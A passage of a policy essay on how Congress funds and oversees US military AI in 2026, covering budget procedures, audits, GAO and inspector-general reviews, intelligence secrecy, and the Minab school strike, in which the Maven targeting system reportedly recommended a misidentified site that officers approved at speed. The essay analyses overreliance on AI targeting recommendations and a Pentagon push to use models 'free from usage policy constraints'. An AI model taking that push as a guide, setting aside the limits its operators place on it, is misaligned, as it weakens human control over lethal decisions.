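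Appropriation releases the money. The House Appropriations Committee also gave the DAWG $1 billion. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary of its bill, listed an "additional" $3 billion for the group, which could mean a total of $3 billion or $4 billion. The Senate committee spread this money across the armed services. That may help the Army, Navy and Air Force work together on drones, but legislators may have to look through several sets of accounts to find out what the DAWG is doing.

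| Bill | Money for the DAWG | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| House NDAA | $1 billion | House passed it in July, 216–212 |
| Senate NDAA | $1 billion, with conditions | Senate vote to take it up failed in July, 50–46 |
| House defence appropriations | $1 billion | Committee approved it in June |
| Senate defence appropriations | $3 billion "additional" | Committee draft, 15 November |
| One-time package | $53.6 billion requested | Unlikely to pass after the election |

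The Senate vote failed despite winning a majority because taking up a bill normally requires 60 votes. None of these bills had become law by early December. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what the DAWG received the year before, though it looks like a deep cut next to the $54.6 billion request. Agencies that expect Congress to trim their requests have a reason to ask for more.

Once Congress has appropriated money, the Pentagon chooses the contractor and signs the contract. Legislators can still demand a briefing or refuse more money the following year. They also have some control when the Pentagon wants to move large sums from one programme to another, because it normally asks the defence committees first. Novelly (2026) reported in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* that in June 2026 the House accepted a transfer of classified Air Force funds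 but stopped a withdrawal from the Navy.

### When Congress misses the deadline

Fiscal 2027 began, as usual, without a defence appropriations law. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, by the think tank CSIS, found that the Pentagon started 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap law or a shutdown. A stopgap funds the Pentagon at roughly the previous year's level and bars it from starting new programmes or raising production rates unless Congress makes an exception. For the DAWG, last year's level is at most $225.9 million.

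Stopgap budgets restrain new AI purchases without anyone judging whether they are good, and let old purchases continue without a fresh review. If an intelligence office bought name-ranking software last year, it can keep paying for it under a stopgap, no matter how many innocent people the software flags.

The current stopgap funding bill expires on 11 December 2026. Senator Mike Rounds expects another to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), and the White House wants extra defence money attached to it. Senate Democrats want limits on offensive action against Iran in return for meeting other Pentagon needs. Some Republican senators have reportedly been receptive, but *Quote of the Day* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the House Speaker didn't know the details and would prefer to vote on the NDAA separately.

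Delay helps the Democrats, who take over both houses in January. They are likely to approve a defence budget of only about $1 trillion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026). An analyst quoted there called the NDAA's chances of passing "a coin toss". The reported disputes are about Iran, domestic spending and the size of the total, and hardly at all about whether the DAWG's drones are worth buying, so the outcome will be weak evidence of what Congress thinks of them.

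### One-time money

The Pentagon wanted Congress to provide the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. Republicans could then have approved the money without Democratic support. Officials also said one-time money would give them more flexibility over how and when to use it, MeriTalk reported.

Flexible funding is harder for Congress to track. In 2025, Congress provided roughly $152 billion for defence through a reconciliation law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law lacked the usual statement linking its provisions to individual budget lines. About 70% of the new request would have gone to department-wide accounts managed by the Defense Secretary's office. CSIS concludes that the limited public detail about these accounts restricts oversight.

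It also makes the money harder to take back. Yearly funding stops unless Congress renews it, but the Pentagon has until fiscal 2029 to commit the money from the 2025 law. If Republicans had given the DAWG its $53.6 billion on similar terms before the midterms, the new Congress would have needed either President Trump's signature to cancel it or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 256 and 55 respectively.

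Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee disliked the arrangement too. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, drafted under a Republican majority, argues that weapons makers need steady yearly orders before they will expand their factories. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after getting it. The committee's bill therefore moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request, including the DAWG's extra $3 billion, into yearly appropriations.

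The bill still totals about $1.07 trillion, within about $25 million of the Pentagon's yearly request for the same accounts. To fit the new items, the committee had to cut or postpone others. For example, it would pay for several ships in instalments, which frees money now but leaves later Congresses to pay the rest. The committee gains some power from the change, because the armed services committees write the defence parts of reconciliation bills. Its self-interest probably helps the public here, since future legislators would get a yearly vote on the money.

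Congress hasn't provided any of the $350 billion. The House adopted a budget plan in July that allowed only $60 billion of one-time defence money, and the Senate put off its own vote. After the midterms, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option.

### Software in the operations budget

Large weapons usually have their own budget lines, but AI software often doesn't. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reports that military headquarters mostly pay for it from operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover training, repairs and fuel. A headquarters with $200 million for operations could spend $5 million of it on targeting software and fly fewer training hours without changing the total that Congress sees. If legislators disliked the software and cut the account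 by $5 million, the headquarters could keep the software and cut more training.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the armed forces, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from the extra funding he wants. He complains that too little money is available because the war with Iran has drained the operations accounts, and he asks Congress to create a separate budget line for AI software. That would probably help his company, but it would also help legislators who wanted to cut the software or ask what it does.

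The Pentagon has a special appropriation for software, though it is still a limited pilot. It lets programmes use one kind of money to develop, buy and maintain software, instead of separating these stages, which is often impossible when a system changes every week. Legislators lose some detail about each stage but can see the whole programme in one place, which seems worthwhile for AI.

### Emergency requests and the war with Iran

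Governments can also ask for money outside the yearly budget when something unexpected happens. In June 2026 the White House requested $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for the Pentagon, and said most of it was for urgent needs connected with the war with Iran. A Pentagon official had told Congress in May that the war had cost $29 billion, an incomplete figure. Defense Secretary Hegseth put the cost at $37.5 billion on 21 July.

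The request was larger partly because it covered more than the immediate costs of fighting. In written testimony, Hegseth divided most of the Pentagon's share into about $17 billion for operations, readiness and replacing lost equipment, and about $46 billion for "accelerating critical capabilities". The $46 billion included $21 billion for munitions, some of which would rebuild stocks, and nearly $12 billion for items such as drones, satellite networks and advanced computing.

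One item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", five times the DAWG's yearly request. Lackey reports that the budget request had no detail on what this would buy, so a legislator couldn't tell whether the money was for protecting hospital records or for armed drones.

This emergency request met resistance, although such requests often pass quickly because few legislators want to seem to be denying supplies to troops in combat. Democrats opposed the war, and their senators asked why the Pentagon needed more money when it still had unused money from 2025. By late August CSIS thought the request unlikely to pass, and Republicans were trying to fund much of it through reconciliation instead. The war's unpopularity seems to have made Congress more careful with other spending too.

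### Agreements outside the usual contract rules

Ordinary federal contracts come with detailed rules on competition, pricing and ownership of data. Congress has also allowed the Pentagon to use "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most of these rules, to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. The two sides can negotiate most terms from scratch, often much faster than under an ordinary contract. The Pentagon used this kind of agreement with OpenAI in 2025.

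A company that successfully completes a prototype under such an agreement can receive a production contract without competing again, as long as the Pentagon chose it for the prototype through competition. An AI system can therefore go from a $2 million trial to a much larger purchase before legislators think of it as a programme. Congress still controls the total, since the Pentagon can't spend more than Congress appropriates. But legislators may have less information about whether the price is fair than they would under an ordinary contract. The difference is probably small for a standard chatbot, because the ordinary rules also require little cost data on commercial products, and larger for a targeting system built to order.

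### Secret lines

The government publishes little more than totals for intelligence spending. For fiscal 2024, the totals were $76.5 billion for national intelligence and $29.8 billion for military intelligence. The details are in classified annexes, which members of the relevant committees can read but can't discuss in public. The Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its comparison of the 2027 bills, so the comparison doesn't cover AI that the intelligence agencies buy in secret.

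Congress has still used its budget power to stop a surveillance programme. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of records, possibly including travel, medical and financial data. After a public outcry, Congress first restricted the programme, then ended its funding in the defence appropriations law for fiscal 2004 and closed the office that ran it.

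But the same law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, under terms in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of the research had moved to an office at the National Security Agency under new names. The members of Congress who agreed to the annex may have had good reasons for keeping these tools, but voters who thought Congress had ended the whole programme were wrong, and most had no way to find out.

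### What auditors find afterwards

The Pentagon failed every department-wide financial audit from the first one, for fiscal 2018, through fiscal 2025. Each time, the auditors issued a disclaimer, meaning they couldn't get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts. The Pentagon has more than $4 trillion in assets spread across thousands of sites, and many of its old computer systems don't share data. The Marine Corps passed its own audit for fiscal 2023, the first of the armed services to do so, which suggests it can be done. A law requires the whole department to pass by the end of 2028.

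These failures make it harder for Congress to find out what the Pentagon owns and how much it paid, though they don't show that anyone stole the money. Passing an audit would not show that the purchases were sensible. A financial auditor can confirm that an office paid $5 million for software and recorded the payment correctly, even if the software is useless or officials use it to spy on journalists.

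The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, examines how agencies buy things as well as their accounts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal bodies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. GAO staff read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

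GAO found that none of the four bodies was systematically recording what it learned from its AI purchases, so one office could repeat another's mistakes, such as setting weak testing requirements or securing too few rights to its data. All four agreed to change their policies. GAO also found that companies sometimes start the process by introducing AI that an agency had not specifically asked for. GAO reviewed only 13 cases and did not choose them at random, so they do not represent all federal AI. The review examined how agencies buy AI and share lessons, not whether the systems were worth their price.

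The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapons programme goes far enough over budget, and then to cancel, restructure or formally recertify the programme. The watchdog group POGO says the government has enforced the law poorly. The House's 2027 defence bill includes two of the three changes POGO wanted. These may have little effect on AI, because Congress has exempted the Pentagon's fast-track software purchases from the rules for major programmes.

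### Niskanen's model

The economist William Niskanen, who had worked at the Pentagon, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that government agencies tend to grow too large. In his model, officials want bigger budgets because these bring them staff, pay and prestige. They also know much more about their agency's costs than the politicians who fund it, so the agency can offer a programme on terms that the legislature will only just accept.

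Suppose *q* drone squadrons are worth 20*q* − *q*² million dollars to Congress, so each extra squadron is worth less than the one before, and each costs $12 million. Congress does best with four squadrons, which are worth $64 million and cost $48 million, a gain of $16 million. But suppose the agency hides the cost of smaller programmes and offers eight squadrons for $96 million or none. Eight are worth $96 million to Congress, so it has no reason to refuse. The programme is then twice the size that is best for Congress, and the $16 million gain is lost.

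Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal argued in 1978 that what an agency can get depends on what happens if Congress rejects its budget proposal. If a rejection leaves last year's two squadrons in place, Congress already gains $12 million, because they are worth $36 million and cost $24 million. It will then accept six squadrons at most. Stopgap laws help here, because a legislature that can fall back on last year's budget is harder to push into a large expansion. If Congress knows the costs and can write its own figure into the bill, it can choose four squadrons.

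Congress will know more about some kinds of AI than others. Companies also sell chatbots to the public, so legislators can compare the Pentagon's price with what other customers pay. They cannot do this for a drone swarm that only one government buys, and the DAWG's reluctance to describe its work leaves them knowing even less.

### Who wanted more?

In the fiscal 2027 bills, the committees approved the yearly request without the one-time package, and the DAWG lost most of what it had asked for. That doesn't fit an agency that can make Congress take all or nothing. But it is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because the package failed over party politics, and partly over how the Pentagon had asked for the money. The yearly bills still authorise a very large increase in defence spending, which Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026)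 puts at about $242 billion over the fiscal 2026 base budget.

Committees have more influence over what the money buys. Senate appropriators almost matched the total request but added about $92 billion in areas they favoured, including munitions and drones. Committees also changed the requests for autonomous systems. The Pentagon requested $2.58 billion in annual funding for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly beside crewed fighters, and the House Armed Services Committee cut this by about 5%. House appropriators cut the $380 million request for uncrewed surface vessels by about a quarter, while the Senate Armed Services Committee nearly doubled it.

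Research on other agencies also suggests that committees matter. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that the kinds of cases the Federal Trade Commission pursued changed with the views of the senators who oversaw it. The commission seemed independent partly because it usually did what those senators wanted, so they rarely needed to intervene. The same may be true of defence agencies, in which case the small number of open fights over AI would be a poor measure of Congress's influence.

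A committee with influence over the budget may not use it as the public would want. Many members of the defence committees represent places with military bases or weapons factories, and they may want a programme for the jobs it brings. A committee that doubles a request for robot boats doesn't fit Niskanen's model, in which the agency wants too much and the legislature holds it back. The committee might know of a threat that the Navy underestimated, or it might want work for a shipyard. In terms of the earlier contest model, legislators can have a high *k* too. Even a committee that weighed costs as citizens do would buy some drones because China was building them.

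The Pentagon also has ways to respond to a cut. According to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026), officials said in June that they would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on drones if the one-time money didn't arrive. This may reflect their military priorities, but it is also a good bargaining threat, since legislators tend to defend weapons that their constituents build.

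Congress can also have trouble getting the executive to spend money. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, describes White House attempts to take more control of defence funds, with mixed results. Congress's persistence seems to have worked for the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. The Pentagon's April request would have ended its funding, but two committees each put in about $1.5 billion for 2027. By late June the White House was trying to move $1.5 billion to the aircraft. Legislators could press for the E-7 because it had its own budget line. They can't press for or against AI software in this way when its cost is part of a headquarters' operating budget.

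## Can legislators and the public find out what AI was asked to do?

Even a detailed budget shows only what an agency bought. To judge whether an AI system serves the public, legislators also need to know what task officials gave it, how they measured success and what happened to the people it affected. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for a legislature to find out. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it makes rules that let citizens, companies and interest groups see what an agency does and complain to the agency, the courts or Congress.

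Many scholars thought Congress neglected its duties because it inspected agencies so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators sensibly preferred to respond to complaints. Inspectors spend much of their time on decisions nobody minds, and their sample may miss the bad ones. When legislators rely on complaints, the people who complain do most of the work of finding problems. Each complaint is about a decision that has upset somebody, and a legislator who puts it right wins that voter's gratitude.

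Some complaints are false or self-serving. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examined when legislators can learn from what others tell them, which depends largely on whether the informant shares the legislators' interests or would suffer for lying. An official who risks prison to reveal a secret programme is therefore fairly believable, but few officials will take that risk.

### Why secrecy weakens complaints most

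Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly stops payments to 9,000 people a year. They all notice, and if one in 100 writes to Congress, legislators get 90 letters a year. The intelligence office's ranking software in the earlier example wrongly picks out about as many people, but none of them loses a payment or receives a notice. If one in 1,000 finds out, and one in 100 of those writes to Congress, legislators get about one letter every 11 years.

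The courts have a similar problem. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a US surveillance law. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't sue because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to, information that the government keeps secret.

Secrecy hampers inspection less. An inspector with a security clearance who drew 40 names at random from the office's weekly list of 200 would find, on average, 37 people who had done nothing, and none of them would need to know about the list. But secrecy still makes inspection harder, because few staff have the clearance, they can't ask outside experts for help, and the agency often decides which documents they see. Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that intelligence oversight also suffers from a lack of interest groups. Farmers' and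 veterans' organisations watch the departments they deal with, but hardly anyone outside the government can watch a spy agency closely.

Much inspection also depends on reports to Congress that Pentagon officials now draft with AI. Under Secretary Michael said drafting could take five hours of staff time instead of 200, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. That would free staff for other work, and Congress could perhaps ask for more reports. But staff who spend 200 hours with the papers may notice a problem nobody asked them to look for.

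### What agencies have to publish

American civilian agencies publish lists of the AI they use. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to update these lists at least once a year. It also requires tests, impact assessments and ongoing monitoring for "high-impact" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a public benefit.

The lists can be useful. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory named the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration agents were using on people in the street. An entry states a system's purpose and output, but usually not how often it is wrong or how its buyers defined success. A reader might learn that an agency ranks people by risk without learning that most of the people ranked highest are innocent.

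Early inventories were also often incomplete. When GAO reviewed 23 civilian agencies in 2023, 20 of them reported about 1,200 current or planned AI uses, but only five gave complete information about each use. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

The Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory at all, as GAO noted in a later review of generative AI. M-25-21 also leaves out AI in a "national security system". The legal definition covers computer systems used for intelligence, codes, weapons or the command of troops, but not routine payroll, logistics and personnel systems. This second exclusion makes little difference to the public in the Pentagon's case, because the whole department is already exempt. It doesn't have to list even the software that schedules truck repairs, though secrecy is a poor reason for leaving that out.

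A 2024 framework made the rules for AI in national security easier to read by listing prohibited uses and uses that needed extra scrutiny. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which has a classified annex, replaced the policy behind that framework and offered nothing comparable, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, opposed the change.

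### Overseers with security clearances

Congress relies mainly on a small number of its members to oversee secret programmes. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations found that the intelligence agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The law requires the President to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert operations, he can limit the first briefing to eight congressional leaders.

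Members may be briefed on a programme and still not understand it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, learned that the National Security Agency was intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he couldn't consult his staff. A senator briefed this way on a machine-learning system would have even more reason to want an expert present.

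Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, have larger staffs and can carry out inspections and take complaints. A 2024 evaluation by the DoD Inspector General examined the governance of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It found that the directive setting out the office's powers was due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials said the lack of a final directive had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. The inspectors had also planned to examine how the office buys and develops AI, but dropped this to concentrate on the missing policy.

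The Pentagon inspector general's independence has limits. The Defense Secretary can stop an inquiry to protect operational plans or intelligence, though he must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Intelligence employees and contractors can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law covers serious abuses and violations but excludes differences of opinion about policy. An analyst's report that a colleague is ranking journalists would probably qualify. An analyst who thinks that 185 innocent people a week is too many might be told that this is a policy disagreement,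 although that concern may be more important for legislators to hear.

Employees may also have less confidence in the system now. In a September 2025 speech to senior officers, Defense Secretary Hegseth promised that the inspector general would receive "no more anonymous complaints", arguing that people had used complaints to damage good officers' careers. False complaints do harm, but a rule against anonymity also deters honest ones, especially in a small classified programme where colleagues could guess who had complained.

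### The offices that check military AI

GAO can inspect the Pentagon for Congress without waiting for a complaint. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had 378 known AI uses in February. Officials thought the real total was probably higher, so even the department's own AI office did not have a full list.

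The office's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the GAO review. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help the armed services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy with a guide to generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with difficulties they had in those months. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

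The plan gives those three employees only part of the safety work and leaves most of it to the armed services and agencies, so GAO asked ten of these organizations about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output once it was in use. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies, at least on paper. The ten cases can't represent the whole department, and the answers date from the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil existed.

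Secrecy and commercial confidentiality also hampered the people trying to follow the rules. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said suppliers told it too little about the data and algorithms in their models.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staff shortage. But a full division of ten might not bring more caution. It could spend its time removing suppliers' restrictions, because the department's January 2026 strategy redefined Responsible AI to include using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses.

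The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Retired general Jack Shanahan, who ran the office's predecessor, said the change signaled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority, while supporters said it would help the Pentagon move AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. Later spending requests suggest that AI is still a priority, but the office itself may not be, and it now has less power to make the armed services follow its safety guidance.

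Another office tests whether equipment works in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon has also asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

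The armed services have their own testers, so some duplication is likely. It was deliberate, because a service that wants a weapon has a reason to test it leniently. AI also needs more testing than most equipment. A tank stays much the same in the three months after it passes a test, but a targeting system may receive a dozen updates in that time, any of which could change the errors it makes.

### The school in Minab

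On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat.

The mistake seems to have begun with an old American military record that classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the people choosing targets never saw it, partly because their computer systems didn't share information. CNN's sources said the platform for developing targets also carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which senior officers ignored for "expediency", according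 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI's part is harder to establish. Bloomberg, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, reported that the Maven Smart System put the site among its recommended targets because military records still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The same people said that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. No major account describes software ordering the strike or firing the missiles. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, and he had not led the inquiry.

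Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* used its own sources and gave a different account. The two accounts are partly compatible. People let the record go out of date and ignored the warnings, so the original error was human. But Maven could have made that error more dangerous by presenting an outdated record as a recommendation, which a tired officer may mistake for a fresh judgement. The main dispute is whether anyone would have caught the error without Maven, and no public evidence settles it.

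Speed probably mattered. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A single team checking them all within 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have had nearly half an hour. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed how many people checked the targets or how long they took. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

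Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm, whose job was to prevent such errors, never assessed the site, and connected this with staff cuts. Congress had created a Pentagon office for this work, but Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after he took over, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2026). These cuts may explain part of the disaster more simply than AI does.

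### What the companies said

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be true in a narrow sense. If officers asked Maven to compile targets from existing records and it did so correctly, the software worked as ordered even though it recommended a school. To judge the request, outsiders would need to know whether anyone had asked Maven to exclude sites with old records, or at least rank them lower.

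Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He has a commercial reason to distance himself from the disaster, but he quite plausibly didn't know, because a supplier normally can't see what a customer does on classified networks. That also prevents the companies that understand these models best from reporting misuse.

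### Who investigated, and what they published

By 5 March, the military knew from an initial inquiry that it was probably responsible for the school strike, as Reuters reported that day (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A general from outside Central Command then led an independent investigation, interviewed service members and submitted findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relies mostly on CNN's sources for this account. One official said the investigation continued after April because some of the mistakes went back years.

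The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally also have reviewed all the available evidence soon after such a strike, but by early July military leaders had not ordered that review. One source told CNN that the review couldn't run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an agency assessment of strikes on Iran contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" the country's nuclear programme. The agency's director lost his job after that assessment reached the press. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews, even though commanders who were still choosing targets could have learned from them.

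Legislators asked for the findings several times. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the war, and in July more than two dozen senators demanded publication within a week. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. The Pentagon had still published nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials withheld evidence that voters could have used in the midterms.

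The Pentagon was more open about an earlier disaster of this kind. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Less than seven months later, Central Command published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages and announced that it had disciplined 16 people. Nine months after Minab, the public depends on leaks, a UN mission with no access to American records, and reporting such as the Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

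Minab therefore only partly fits McCubbins and Schwartz's account of complaints. The families of the dead know what happened, but they don't vote in American elections and have little chance in American courts. Journalists and officials willing to talk raised the alarm for them. This worked because reporters could compare the visibly ruined school with satellite pictures. An AI system that put an innocent person under surveillance would leave no comparable visible evidence.

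Congress could learn much more. Once Democrats take over its committees in January, they can demand the investigator's report, the date of each record Maven used and the warnings officers saw. They could also ask how long people spent on each target and what share of Maven's recommendations they rejected. A rejection rate close to zero would suggest that approval had become a formality. It might also mean that the recommendations were very good, so the committee would need to check a sample of them.

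The executive can still delay. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after that Congress had ended. Conditions on funding may work faster. The Senate's 2027 defence bill already puts Hegseth's travel budget at risk over late reports, and a similar clause could cover Minab.

### Do the security agencies govern themselves?

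The legal scholar Michael Glennon would expect little from these demands. His *National Security and Double Government* (2014) tries to explain why President Obama kept so many of the security policies he had criticised as a candidate. Glennon borrowed from Walter Bagehot, who wrote in the 1860s that Britain's monarchy impressed the public while the cabinet quietly governed. Glennon argued that Congress, the President and the courts have come to fill the monarchy's role in America, while several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most national security decisions.

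Glennon explains the officials' influence without alleging a conspiracy. The officials have expertise, time and secret information that legislators lack. They also have reason to exaggerate threats, because the public will blame an official who missed an attack far more than one who prepared for an attack that never came. Elected politicians go along because they don't want to have overruled the experts if a disaster follows, or to admit how little they control. Voters know too little to object. On this view, new oversight laws achieve little, because the institutions that would have to enforce them are already weak.

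Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer, had argued nearly the opposite in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He thought that courts, journalists, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers had watched presidents more closely after the September 2001 attacks than in any earlier war, and had forced real changes. Obama may also have kept his predecessor's policies because he found them reasonable after reading the intelligence, or because those checks had already removed the worst parts.

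Recent events don't fit Glennon's account very well. Political appointees have halved the test office, dismissed inspectors general and cut the staff who protect civilians. An intelligence agency also lost its director for contradicting the President, which would be unlikely if the agency governed itself. Glennon's description of Congress fits better, since members of both houses spent much of 2026 asking for a report that the executive already had. But the people withholding it seem to include political appointees as well as career officers.

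Defenders of secrecy reply that the public can't know everything without the enemy knowing it too. If the Pentagon published how its targeting software recognises a missile launcher, other armies would disguise their launchers. A spy who knew what behaviour the ranking software looked for would avoid it. They think cleared legislators from both parties should see the secrets and judge them for everyone else.

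Oversight by cleared legislators and their staff can work. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee spent years reading more than six million pages about the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, and in 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages despite the agency's resistance. But a cleared legislator who objects to a secret programme may be unable to do anything about it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't legally explain why. The public found out three months later, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's collection of phone records, along with many secrets that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Congress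 ended the bulk collection in 2015.

Overseers with security clearances are therefore necessary but probably not enough, especially when most of them support a programme. Publishing totals would help. The intelligence agencies already report each year how often the FBI searched for Americans in data gathered by foreign surveillance. The figure fell from nearly 3 million in 2021, when one huge search inflated it, to about 57,000 in 2023, after criticism led the FBI to change its procedures. The office with the ranking software could likewise report that it had reviewed 10,400 people in a year and cleared more than 9,000 of them. A foreign spy would learn very little from those numbers, and the public would have its first real chance to object.

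## Who decides what the military may use AI for?

The public benefits from learning what the military asked an AI system to do only if somebody can then forbid that use. In the United States, limits on the military's use of AI can come from a contract with the supplier, an order by the President or the Defense Secretary, an Act of Congress, or a court ruling.

| Limit | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it, and how soon |
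|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The agency and the supplier | Both together, though one side may be able to end it alone | The supplier, usually after the event and only if it finds out |
| Executive order or directive | The President or the department | The same office or its next holder, alone | Superiors in the chain of command, at once if they want to |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Congress, in the same way | Congress, by withholding money, and courts, if somebody has the right to sue |
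| Court ruling | Judges | A higher court, or Congress where the ruling interprets a statute | Judges, within weeks in an emergency but often only after years |

The fiercest American dispute over military AI in 2026 was about the wording of a contract.

### The order for "any lawful use"

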